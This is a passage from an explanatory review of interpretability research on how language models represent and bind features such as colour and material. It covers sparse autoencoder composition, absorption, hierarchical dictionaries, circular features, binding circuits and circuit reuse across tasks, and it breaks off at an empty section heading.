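A dictionary with separate features reproduces *x* with two activities of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with a "red circle" feature can use the direction halfway between them:

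d_red circle = (d_red + d_circle) / √2

Dividing by √2 gives this direction a length of 1, as training requires. The feature must have an activity of √2 to reproduce *x*, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reproduce the vector perfectly, but the composed one has a penalty about 30% lower. A limit on the number of active features also favours the composed dictionary, because it uses one feature instead of two.

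*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a 2024 study by Anders and colleagues, tested whether this happens. It introduces the problem with the five colours and three shapes, but the researchers trained a simpler network on two sets of two features. Every input contained one feature from each set, and the network compressed the four features into two dimensions. It stored the two features in each set as opposite directions, with the two sets at right angles to each other. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed vectors, already knowing which four directions the autoencoders should find.

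The autoencoders mostly found the four pairs instead of the original features. When the two features in an input always had equal strength, only one of five autoencoders recovered even a single original feature. The autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly when the researchers let the two strengths vary independently, which suggests that equal strengths weren't the reason they learned pairs. Changing the learning rate or the size of the penalty didn't reliably help, and neither did adding a penalty on overlapping directions.

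They also trained autoencoders on data in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature. More autoencoders found the original features, but many still learned pairs. The penalty alone doesn't easily explain why. With only pair features, representing a single feature of strength 1 takes two of them at activity 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41 instead of 1. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty over this mixture of inputs is about 0.63 for separate features and 0.77 for pairs. Some autoencoders may therefore have learned a solution with a higher penalty than necessary.

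This result clearly shows that the failure can happen, but it is weak evidence about how often it happens in language models. Two sets of two features make four features and four pairs, so a dictionary needs no more entries for the pairs than for the separate features. With five colours and three shapes, it needs 15 entries for the pairs instead of 8 for the separate features, and each pair occurs less often than its colour or shape. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the original features when the sets are large, though perhaps not when two features nearly always occur together.

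### Colour and material together

The same calculation applies to "red" and "wooden". If their directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1, two separate features incur a total penalty of 2, while a single "red wooden" feature incurs 1.41. Adding "box" raises the penalty to 3 for separate features and to √3, or about 1.73, for a single "red wooden box" feature. The reduction grows with each added property, but so does the number of features needed. Ten colours, ten materials and ten objects need 30 separate features or 1,000 composed ones. A dictionary of limited size would probably have composed features only for common combinations.

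"Red wooden" is a constructed example. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a circuit traced through colour and material features in a language model. Neuronpedia has material features that could form part of such a circuit, but they don't show how a model combines material with colour. If a dictionary contained a "red wooden" feature, an attribution graph might show it as a single node, without showing how the two properties were combined. Ablating the "red" feature would also leave the colour in place wherever the "red wooden" feature carried it.

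The closest comparison comes from FLUX.1, a model that generates images from written prompts. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced circuits in this model and found a feature that is active on red regions of any object, so the model represents the colour separately to some extent. The feature receives input from colour words, but also from objects that are usually red. This helps explain why the model often drew a red stop sign when the prompt asked for a white one.

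Suppressing the red feature corrected only a minority of such images. Also suppressing three features for the associated objects gave the requested colour in 26 to 30 of 30 images for each of three prompts. But when the prompt asked for a blue strawberry on a white plate, the same intervention destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the colour was part of what made the object recognisable. A separate colour feature therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers can change an object's colour without changing anything else.

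### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting. For example, *A is for Absorption*, a study by Chanin and colleagues, describes a mathematics feature that may split into algebra and geometry. Splitting can be useful if the model makes the same distinction. It causes problems when the model relies on the broad category and the dictionary no longer has a feature for it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a case with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but no feature for punctuation in general.

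Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature remains but no longer fires on some of the cases it should cover. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a feature for female names stops firing on "Lily" once the dictionary has a separate feature for that name. Anyone who looked only at the text that activates the broad feature most strongly would still label it "female names".

The incentive is the same as for "red circle". Suppose every text about steel also activates the model's direction for metal. A dictionary with "metal" and "steel" features incurs a penalty of 2 on such text. If the "steel" feature instead writes both directions, "metal" can stay off and the penalty falls to 1.41. The "metal" feature still activates on text about iron, so it now means "metal other than steel". The dictionary copies the model's activity as accurately as before. But ablating "metal" would have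 no effect on sentences about steel, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat steel as a metal.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They tested many of Google's published autoencoders for Gemma 2. Some features seemed to represent a particular first letter, but none identified it as well as a linear probe on the model's activity. In one case they studied closely, the feature for the letter failed to fire on a word, and a more specific feature carried that information instead. Adjusting the dictionary's size and sparsity reduced the problem but did not remove it.

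*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with more absorption in larger and sparser dictionaries. But it notes that these rates compare dictionary features with probes researchers trained for concepts they chose. The model may not use those concepts as units, so a dictionary that doesn't match the probes could still describe the model correctly. The first-letter intervention is better evidence, though it covers only one feature.

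Several groups have proposed ways to reduce splitting and absorption. *C²R* (2026) attributes these problems to training that measures sparsity separately on each input. The usual objective doesn't reward a dictionary for using the same "metal" feature on every text about metal. *C²R* adds a term that encourages consistent feature choices across a batch of inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of accuracy.

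### No single correct dictionary

Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) wrote that this set of features would have to be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller features). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly in GPT-2 Small.

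To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, researchers added features from a larger one and measured how accurately the result copied the model's activity. Some features improved the copy by adding missing information, while others made it worse by duplicating information already there. A feature's effect could largely be predicted from how similar its direction was to those in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one for "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary of 768.

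Other features in the larger dictionary closely matched several features in the smaller one, as "blue square" would match both "blue" and "square". To examine such cases, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. Its task was to rebuild each direction from a few of 2,304 more basic ones. It used about four on average, and the parts were often readable:

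- "Albert Einstein" broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital *E*.
- "Rugby" broke down into several kinds of sports vocabulary, words that start with *R* and references to Ireland.
- "Android" broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled features from smaller dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2 Small.

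This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are not atomic. The parts are not necessarily the true units, though, since they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. "Einstein" may contain information that no combination of "scientist" and "German" captures. The parts may also not be concepts in the ordinary sense. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes four features that fire on the word "growing", the top two of which mainly represent its "-ing" form. The paper considers this far from a breakdown of the word's meaning, but acknowledges that one example from a one-layer model proves little.

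Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. The number of colour features is therefore partly the researcher's choice, but some choices can still be better than others. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, compared learned features with arbitrary mixtures of them. On each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token, removed different subsets and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They then checked how well adding up the effects of individual features predicted each change.

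The next test replaced the 16 features with random mixtures that had the same total and covered the same space. The learned features had more nearly additive effects than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the choice of units is not arbitrary. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, adding up the individual effects typically left about 2% of the variation unexplained with learned features and 12% with mixtures.

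The effects of learned features were still not perfectly additive. Allowing for interactions between pairs improved the predicted ranking of subsets in every setting, but raised the average rank correlation only from 0.978 to 0.996. Interactions mattered much more when the researchers steered with combinations of features on difficult exam questions, where the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.78. The separate effects of "red" and "wooden" may therefore predict their combined effect well in ordinary text, but poorly when researchers increase both at once.

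### Dictionaries with a hierarchy

A dictionary that forces "metal" and "steel" to compete for the same text is likely to lose one of them or leave gaps. Hierarchical dictionaries let both be active. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build on evidence that language models represent a specific concept as a general one plus a correction:

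"corgi" = "dog" + "corgi, given dog"

The dictionary has a top level of general features, each with its own small autoencoder of 16 or 64 sub-features. A sub-feature can be active only when its parent is, and each parent uses one at a time. "Steel" can therefore only add to "metal", not replace it.

Researchers trained hierarchical dictionaries of features on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, recorded while the model processed Wikipedia articles in several languages. These dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately than ordinary ones. Many of the feature groups also made sense, such as a feature for marriage with sub-features for engagement and divorce. Matryoshka dictionaries have the same goal but use a flat list, in which some groups of features are trained to be coarser than others.

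Better accuracy is some evidence for the hierarchy, but finding a hierarchy in the dictionary is little evidence, because the design imposes one. A tree also suits some relations better than others. Steel clearly belongs under metal because it is a kind of metal, but "red wooden" belongs equally under "red" and "wooden". If each sub-feature can have only one parent, the dictionary has to place "red wooden" under one of them or keep the two properties separate.

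### Features that need several dimensions

All these dictionaries represent each feature as a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features need two or more dimensions. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together, and irreducible otherwise. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds an example of parts that are never active together.

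A circle is the clearest irreducible case. A point's horizontal position on a circle limits its vertical position, and no rotation makes the two independent. Sparse autoencoders tend to break a circle up into many features, each covering a short stretch, because this lowers the sparsity penalty. For a point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1, the penalty is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 if the dictionary uses one horizontal and one vertical feature, but only 1 if it uses a feature that points straight at the point.

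Engels and colleagues used this tendency to search for circles:

1. Group dictionary features whose directions are similar.
2. Rebuild the model's activity using only the features in one group.
3. Plot the result in the few dimensions where it varies most, and check whether it is reducible.

In GPT-2 Small, this revealed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. All three were among the groups scored as most irreducible. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing the position on these circles affected the model's answers to questions that involve counting forward through days or months, so the models use the circles to calculate the answers. The seven separate weekday features that Clarke and colleagues found in an early layer of GPT-2 Small may therefore be only one way of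 describing the weekday family.

Language models might also represent colours in a loop, since people arrange hues in a wheel. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in a model that converts text into vectors, the vectors for colour words lie roughly on a loop when reduced to three dimensions. The loop runs from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. Engels and colleagues showed that language models use such loops to answer questions about days and months, but no one has yet shown this for colour.

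Other evidence suggests that language models capture human colour perception only loosely. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, gave six models written descriptions of colours such as "dark green". They compared the distances between the resulting vectors with how different the colours look to people. The match scored between 0 and 0.2, where 1 is perfect, and was best in the early to middle layers. The distances matched better between languages, scoring 0.15 to 0.7.

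Even so, a simple classifier sorted the colours with 96.7% accuracy at the layers that best matched human perception. The models can therefore distinguish colours well without placing them at humanlike distances. These vectors were averages over whole descriptions, so they mix colour with everything else in the wording and may understate how orderly the underlying colour features are.

If hue forms a loop inside a language model, "red" and "orange" features would be neighbouring stretches of one feature, and larger dictionaries could keep dividing it more finely. Materials have no such order. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, wood, steel and gold would count as separate features if they never occurred together. Colour and material could then need different kinds of units, even though both are adjectives in a phrase such as "red wooden".

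## Tracking which colour and material belong to which object

Whatever units a model uses for colour and material, it also has to keep track of which object each property belongs to. Take the phrase "a red steel cup and a blue wooden bowl". If the model added its six main features together in one vector, the result would be

x = d_red + d_steel + d_cup + d_blue + d_wooden + d_bowl

"A blue steel cup and a red wooden bowl" has the same sum, so no later layer could work out from *x* which object is red. A model must keep track of which attribute belongs to which object, a task researchers call the binding problem. Composed features such as "red cup" would remove the ambiguity, but only for combinations that have their own feature.

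A transformer keeps a separate vector at each token, which helps it track which properties belong to which object but isn't enough by itself. Each token can only receive information from earlier tokens, so in "red cup" the vector at "red" can't record that a cup is coming. The model has to link the two at "cup" or later, then retrieve that link when asked about the cup.

### Measuring binding

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding in terms of two descriptions of a scene. The feature code *F* lists which features are present anywhere in it. The object code *O* lists which combinations of features are present as objects. The binding information in a representation *Z*, beyond what the features alone explain, is

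I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Here I(O; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *O*.

Suppose a text always describes a cup and a bowl. One is red and the other blue, and one is steel and the other wooden. The feature code is the same every time, but there are four possible object codes. If they are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 2 bits. The sum *x* provides neither bit. A vector that reveals only the cup's colour provides 1 bit, and one that also reveals its material provides both.

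Huang and colleagues applied the measure to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and keep a vector for each. They showed pictures of 18 coloured shapes to DINOv2-Large, an image model from Meta, and trained classifiers to recover which colour went with which shape. A linear classifier recovered less than 1% of the binding information from the single vector that summarises the image. A classifier that could multiply pairs of that vector's entries recovered 38%, and a deep network recovered 42%. A classifier that could choose among all the patch vectors recovered 94%.

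Separate vectors therefore preserved the binding information much better than one summary did. But these figures measure what a classifier can extract, and the model may not use all of it.

### Tags and copies

One solution to the binding problem is to attach matching tags to an object and its attributes. Feng and Steinhardt reported in 2024 that language models do this with binding identifiers, which are abstract vectors that don't depend on the words they link. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, describe the tagging as vector addition. With tags t₁ and t₂, the vectors would be

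"red": d_red + t₁  "cup": d_cup + t₁

"blue": d_blue + t₂  "bowl": d_bowl + t₂

To find the cup's colour, the model looks up the tag on "cup" and then finds the colour with the same tag. The simplest tag would be the object's place in the list, such as first or second.

Li and Webb trained small transformers on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for which the right answer is "tall". When they swapped the binding identifiers inside a trained model, it switched to the other person's attribute 100% of the time. With a training vocabulary of five tokens, the swap worked only 23% of the time, perhaps because the model could rely on particular words instead. A network with no attention also reached 100%, so binding identifiers don't require a transformer. However, these networks learned only this task, and ordinary language gives a model many other cues.

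The other solution is to copy the attribute onto the object's token. Attention heads that look at the previous token could do this. Olah thinks such heads turn a feature X into a distinct feature meaning "the previous token was X". In "red steel cup", the vector at "cup" could then contain "the previous token was steel" and "the token before that was red". Because these features have different directions from the originals, later layers could distinguish a cup described as red from the word "red" itself.

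### The colour-key circuit

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, found circuits of both kinds in 12-layer transformers trained on a retrieval task. The prompt has a list that pairs colours with shapes, a second list that pairs the shapes with item labels, and a question that gives only a colour. With the cup and bowl in place of shapes, it might read:

red cup, blue bowl; bowl A, cup B; red?

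The answer is B. In what Buzeta and colleagues call the colour-key circuit, the model finds it in five steps:

1. In the first list, "cup" attends to "red" beside it and copies the colour.
2. In the second list, "cup" attends to the earlier "cup" and copies "red" from it.
3. The label "B" copies "red" from the "cup" beside it.
4. The answer position, at the end of the prompt, copies "red" from the question.
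5. The answer position attends to the label that carries the same colour, and the model outputs "B".

The first three steps don't depend on the question. By the time the question arrives, "A" already carries "blue" and "B" already carries "red".

Some of the trained models used a variant that matches on shape. The first step is the same, but at the question's "red", the model then finds the object marked red and copies "cup" from it. The label "B" also carries "cup", so at the answer position the model looks for a matching object instead of a matching colour.

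A third circuit, the positional one, matches places in the list instead of copying a colour onto an object. The question's "red" attends to the "red" in the first list and copies its place in the list. Separately, the second "cup" attends to the first "cup" and copies its place, and the label "B" then copies that place from the second "cup". The answer position selects the label whose place matches the one copied by the question's "red". This works because a colour and its object occupy the same place in the list.

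| Token | What it carries in the colour-key circuit | What it carries in the positional circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "cup" in the first list | red | no colour |
| "cup" in the second list | red | first place |
| Label "B" | red | first place |
| "red" in the question | red | first place |
| Answer position | red | first place |

Buzeta and colleagues tested these accounts with attention knockout, in which they blocked attention from one token to another and measured the drop in accuracy. Both circuits needed three connections: from the second "cup" to the first, from the label to the object beside it, and from the answer position to the question. The positional circuit also needed the connection from the question's colour to the same colour in the first list. The colour-key circuit instead needed the connection from the object in the first list to its colour.

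Because the circuits share three connections, knockouts alone can't show what information those connections carry, so the researchers trained linear probes to read colour and position from each token. In the positional models, the probes could read an object's position at its token, but not its colour. In the colour-key models, the probes could read colour first at the object in the first list, then at the object and label in the second, which matches the order of the steps. A probe can detect information that a model never uses, but that is unlikely here because blocking the copying of colour reduced accuracy.

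### What training on images changed

All four models trained only on text developed the positional circuit. They were perfect on lists of up to eight objects, the longest in their training, but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer ones. Buzeta and colleagues then trained the same models further, replacing the first list with pictures of coloured shapes, before returning them to text. The image-trained models used one of the two copying circuits, and their accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

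The researchers' explanation is that a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't help identify it. The model has to match on content instead, and it keeps doing so when it returns to text.

An image can take up 196 tokens, so training on longer inputs might also explain the improvement. To test this, the researchers trained the text-only models with 100 filler tokens between pairs. Accuracy on longer lists rose to 57.5%, but the models still relied mainly on position. Adding filler to the image-trained models' text raised their accuracy to 83.6%.

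Longer inputs therefore explain part of the gain, but the images may not explain all of the rest. Before seeing any images, the models were also trained to name the shape that went with a colour, and the colour that went with a shape. That training could also have led them to copy colours onto shapes.

Evidence from larger models is weaker. Buzeta and colleagues compared three generations of Alibaba's Qwen language models with versions that also process images. They swapped activity between prompts for which position and content implied different answers, then measured which had more influence:

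| Generation | Content-to-position ratio, text-only | Content-to-position ratio, with images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The ratio is above 1 even for the text-only models, so content already mattered more than position in them. Probes found more colour information at object tokens in the versions trained on images, as expected if they use the colour-key circuit. But knockouts would have taken too much compute at this size, so no one has confirmed that the large models use the circuit.

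Large language models seem to mix several strategies. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes a third strategy, pointers, alongside matching by position and by content. A model needs pointers when the answer comes before the word in the question, as in "red cup" when the question is about the cup. Because the "red" token comes first, it can't carry information about the cup, so the model relies on the "cup" token, which can carry a pointer back to "red".

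Gur-Arieh and colleagues also traced where binding information travels in a text-only model. They asked the model which box the medicine was in. When they blocked attention from the last token to "medicine" in the question, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention to only the token after "medicine" lowered accuracy by just one point, but blocking both reduced it to 6%. Most of the information about the medicine's box therefore seems to reach the word "medicine" in the question before it moves to the last token.

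### How attention finds the right token

All these circuits depend on attention choosing the right token. Attribution graphs usually hold attention fixed, but Kamath and colleagues explain it by writing each attention score in terms of features. A head compares a query, computed at the token that is looking, with a key, computed at each token it could look at. If sparse autoencoders break both tokens' vectors into features, the score is

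score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms for offsets and reconstruction errors

Here aᵢ is the activity of feature *i* on the query side, bⱼ is the activity of feature *j* on the key side, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. The number in brackets measures how strongly that pair of features raises or lowers the attention score. The head then gives each token a share of attention proportional to e raised to its score.

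Suppose a model is told about a red steel cup and a blue wooden bowl, then asked which object is red. On the query side, the "red" feature has activity 2 and the "asks for an object" feature has activity 1. Earlier heads have copied each colour onto the two words after it, and all key-side activities are 1. The pair weights are 1.5 for "red" with a copied red, −0.5 for "red" with a copied blue, and 2 for "asks for an object" with an object word.

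| Token | From the colour pair | From the object pair | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "steel" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 12% |
| "cup" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 86% |
| "wooden" | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.2% |
| "bowl" | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2% |

Both pairs are necessary because the colour pair alone can't separate "cup" from "steel" and the object pair alone can't separate "cup" from "bowl". Swapping the two colours gives "bowl" a score of 5 and "cup" a score of 1, so attention moves to "bowl" even though the text still contains the same six features.

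Kamath and colleagues found scores that add up in this way in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". One pair of features matches "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary". A second, independent pair matches features for the names of aunts and uncles. The method also showed why Haiku gave the multiple-choice answer "(B) 1945", which the original attribution graph had not explained. The attention heads attended to "correct answer" features, and the researchers could change the model's choice by weakening these features on option B and adding them to another option.

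In one example, researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another attends to it when the colour doesn't fit. "Yellow" with "banana" raises the first set's scores and lowers the second's, while "red" does the opposite. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. When they strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on only the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

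This is good evidence that pairs of features control attention. But the banana question tests general knowledge, whereas the cup and bowl example requires the model to use information from a particular text. Kamath and colleagues leave that kind of binding to future work. Their method also explains attention scores better than it explains a token's final share of attention, which depends on the other tokens' scores too. Interventions can also be difficult. In another example, they had to alter roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending.

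### Which pairs of features matter

A head could respond to any pair of features, so a list of every pair would be far too long to read. An earlier project, *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, shortened the list using query-key transcoders, two sparse dictionaries (one for queries and one for keys) trained together to reproduce where each head attends. They can leave out differences between tokens that would get almost no attention.

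The researchers trained dictionaries of 2,400 features each on three layers of GPT-2 Small. With 12 heads, each layer had about 69 million possible combinations of query feature, key feature and head. They trained a mask to switch off combinations that made no difference to attention. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving 25,000 to 51,000 per layer, and the model's predictions remained nearly as good. One surviving pair links months to numbers that could be the day of the month. But many features and pairs were hard to interpret, and 80–95% of the dictionary features never became active, which the researchers attribute partly to imperfect training.

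In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) choose the property to study in advance. To study colour, for example, they would compare keys whose colour matches the query's with keys whose colour differs, while keeping the material the same. The difference between the average query-key products in the two cases isolates the part of the attention head that matches colours.

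In a small model with known properties, swapping these parts between two tokens moved all the attention from one to the other. Swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect. Lee and colleagues also used the method to locate binding features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. The method can only find properties that a researcher thinks to test, whereas a learned dictionary might reveal unexpected ones. Neuronpedia now lists the most influential feature pairs for attention in Qwen3-1.7B, using dictionaries from the research group OpenMOSS.

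A model can also find an attribute by matching the object and the type of attribute together. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer model that learns facts such as "Alice lives in Paris" from its prompt. The first layer writes an address that is roughly the sum of "Alice" and "lives in", and stores "Paris" separately. The second layer finds the fact whose address matches the question. For the red steel cup, "cup" plus "colour" could lead to "red", and "cup" plus "material" to "steel".

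### When objects share attributes

The clearest failures come from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Campbell and colleagues in which descriptions became steadily less accurate as a scene contained more groups of three objects with shared features, such as a red cup, a red bowl and a blue cup. A model that registered every feature but assigned some to the wrong objects might report a blue bowl. Scenes with more of these groups also contained more objects, so the shared features may not explain the whole decline.

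In another experiment they cite, a model had to describe one cell in a grid of shapes. It reported "a triangle with an X inside", combining parts of two neighbouring cells. Giving the model each cell as a separate image greatly reduced these errors.

The image encoder may lose some of the information about which colour belongs to which shape. Huang and colleagues found that a version of CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, retained a smaller share of this information as the numbers of colours and shapes grew. With seven of each, its summary of the image retained 48%, and that of a higher-resolution version retained 56%. DINOv2, another encoder, retained 94% in its representations of separate image patches. Many vision-language models receive all the patches, so some of their errors may arise because the language model fails to use information it has. Huang and colleagues tested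 only encoders, so their results can't show whether this happens.

The wording of a question can also mark the relevant object. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) placed the question before the image and found a direction that identified the objects the question referred to. Adding this direction to the model's representation of a blue cross could make it count two green shapes instead of one. Such changes worked about 60% of the time for counting and almost always for two other kinds of question. But no two objects in these artificial images shared a colour or shape, so the experiment doesn't show whether the marker prevents errors when they do.

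Text tasks such as Colored Objects, in which a model names the colour of an item in a list, also require binding. But nobody seems to have published a measurement of how binding in text-only models changes as more objects share attributes. Buzeta and colleagues did find failures on text, but these came from longer lists in which each colour still identified one object.

The way attention scores add up suggests why shared attributes could cause errors in text. Suppose a question is about "the red wooden one" and each matching attribute adds 3 to an object's score. The right object scores 6, an object with only one of the attributes scores 3, and one with neither scores 0. The right object gets 98% of the attention when there are ten others with neither attribute, but only 67% when each of the ten has one. An attention head could restore the 98% by doubling the effect of each match, so shared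 attributes make the choice harder but don't make errors inevitable.

A head with too few dimensions could add to the problem. Lee and colleagues found that when two properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, parts of one interacted with parts of the other. A search for "red" might then respond slightly to "steel". Most of their small models still reached 99% accuracy, so this overlap doesn't necessarily lead to wrong answers.

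## Whether different tasks use the same circuits

The best-known evidence that different tasks share a circuit also comes from Colored Objects, the task of naming the colour of an item in a list. Sharing matters because it could let researchers explain many behaviours by studying a few mechanisms. A language model can do so many tasks that, if each had its own circuit, a complete set of circuit diagrams would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

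### One circuit for names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks, indirect object identification and Colored Objects. In indirect object identification, the model completes a text in which one of two names appears twice, such as "Matthew and Robert were at school. Robert gave a ring to". The answer is the other name, Matthew. In the paper's version of Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the colour of one of them.

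They traced both circuits in GPT-2 Medium using path patching. This method runs the model on two prompts with different answers, then replaces one attention head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second. It holds the other heads at their original values, so the change can reach only a chosen target, such as the model's output. Merullo and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those, and so on backwards. The two circuits turned out to have similar steps:

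| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" appears twice | "pencil" appears in the list and the question |
| Direct the later heads | Inhibition heads steer them away from "Robert" | Content-gathering heads steer them towards the pencil |
| Produce the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

The two circuits share 25 (78%) of the 32 heads that appear in at least one of them. Only the name task relies on the three inhibition heads and on a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of the repeated name. Only the colour task relies on the three content-gathering heads.

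On Colored Objects, GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three listed colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active on this task too, but they attend to right and wrong colours alike, so their signal doesn't help. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, as they would attend to the wrong name, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

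This repair is impractical because the researchers had to know the right answer to make it. Part of the gain is unsurprising, since the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Redirecting that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads are better evidence of a shared circuit because they work mainly by influencing other heads. Redirecting them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the name circuit.

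Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits to check whether any two tasks would overlap by as much as 78%. One completes a date range with a later year, and the other names the capital of a country. The date circuit shares only four of its 18 components with Colored Objects and three with the name task. The capitals circuit shares four of its 16 components with both, all of them mover heads. High overlap is therefore not found between every pair of tasks. But the researchers chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task, so the 78% comes from a favourable case and can't be taken as typical.

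### Sequences and string edits

Tasks that are more obviously alike also share parts. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. They put the sequences inside sentences about people's birthdays or lost items, so the model had to pick out the relevant words. To find each circuit, they removed heads and MLPs one at a time, leaving each one out if performance stayed above 80% of normal.

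All three circuits contain the same chain, in which the first number of each head is its layer, counted from zero:

1. Head 4.4 links members of a sequence to one another.
2. Head 7.11 carries this information to the last token.
3. Head 9.1 attends to the latest member and promotes the one after it.
4. The MLP in layer 9 does most of the work of producing the next member.

Removing any one of these heads from a circuit lowered performance by 28% to 73%, depending on the head and the task. Removing the MLP lowered it by more than 90%. The first head's role seems quite specific. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, it linked the months but not the numerals.

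Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama 2 7B, a much larger model. When they ablated the heads in any one of the three sequence circuits, the model failed on 92% to 100% of two-digit addition and subtraction problems, compared with 20% to 33% when they ablated random heads. They conclude that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. However, they tested only prompts involving mathematics or sequences, so the ablations might have damaged unrelated tasks too. Their random sets also excluded the heads common to all three circuits, which are the most likely to be generally useful.

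A stronger claim is that researchers can combine circuits to obtain new abilities. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this in *Circuit Compositions*, using a small model (58 million parameters) trained only on ten operations that edit a string of symbols. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" writes the whole string twice, and "reverse" writes it backwards.

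To find a circuit, they gave each unit of the attention and MLP outputs a switch between 0 and 1, and trained the switches to make this quantity small:

mismatch with the full model's output + λ × sum of the switches

A larger λ favours smaller circuits. Training gradually forces each switch to be fully on or fully off, and units that are off are held at their average value. To check the method, the researchers applied it to small transformers they had built by hand, and it recovered the known circuits perfectly.

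The circuits for "echo", "repeat" and "swap" could also copy a string, but the copy circuit could do little else. The copy circuit is the smallest of the ten, and most of it is also in the others. We would expect this if the harder operations include copying.

The overlaps themselves are weaker evidence, because some overlap would occur by chance. For most pairs of circuits, 20% to 30% of the units in either circuit were in both. The largest circuit keeps 39% of all units, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 24% on the same measure. The other circuits are smaller, so chance would produce less overlap between them, but probably not close to zero.

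Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit can echo a string, but a circuit with the units of both did so correctly 78% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has modular parts. But the combined circuit also contains more of the original model, which echoes strings correctly more than 95% of the time, so some of the improvement could come from size alone. Combining circuits can also weaken an ability. Adding the reverse circuit to the repeat circuit reduces how often it copies correctly from 90% to 80%.

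### The same features in other texts and languages

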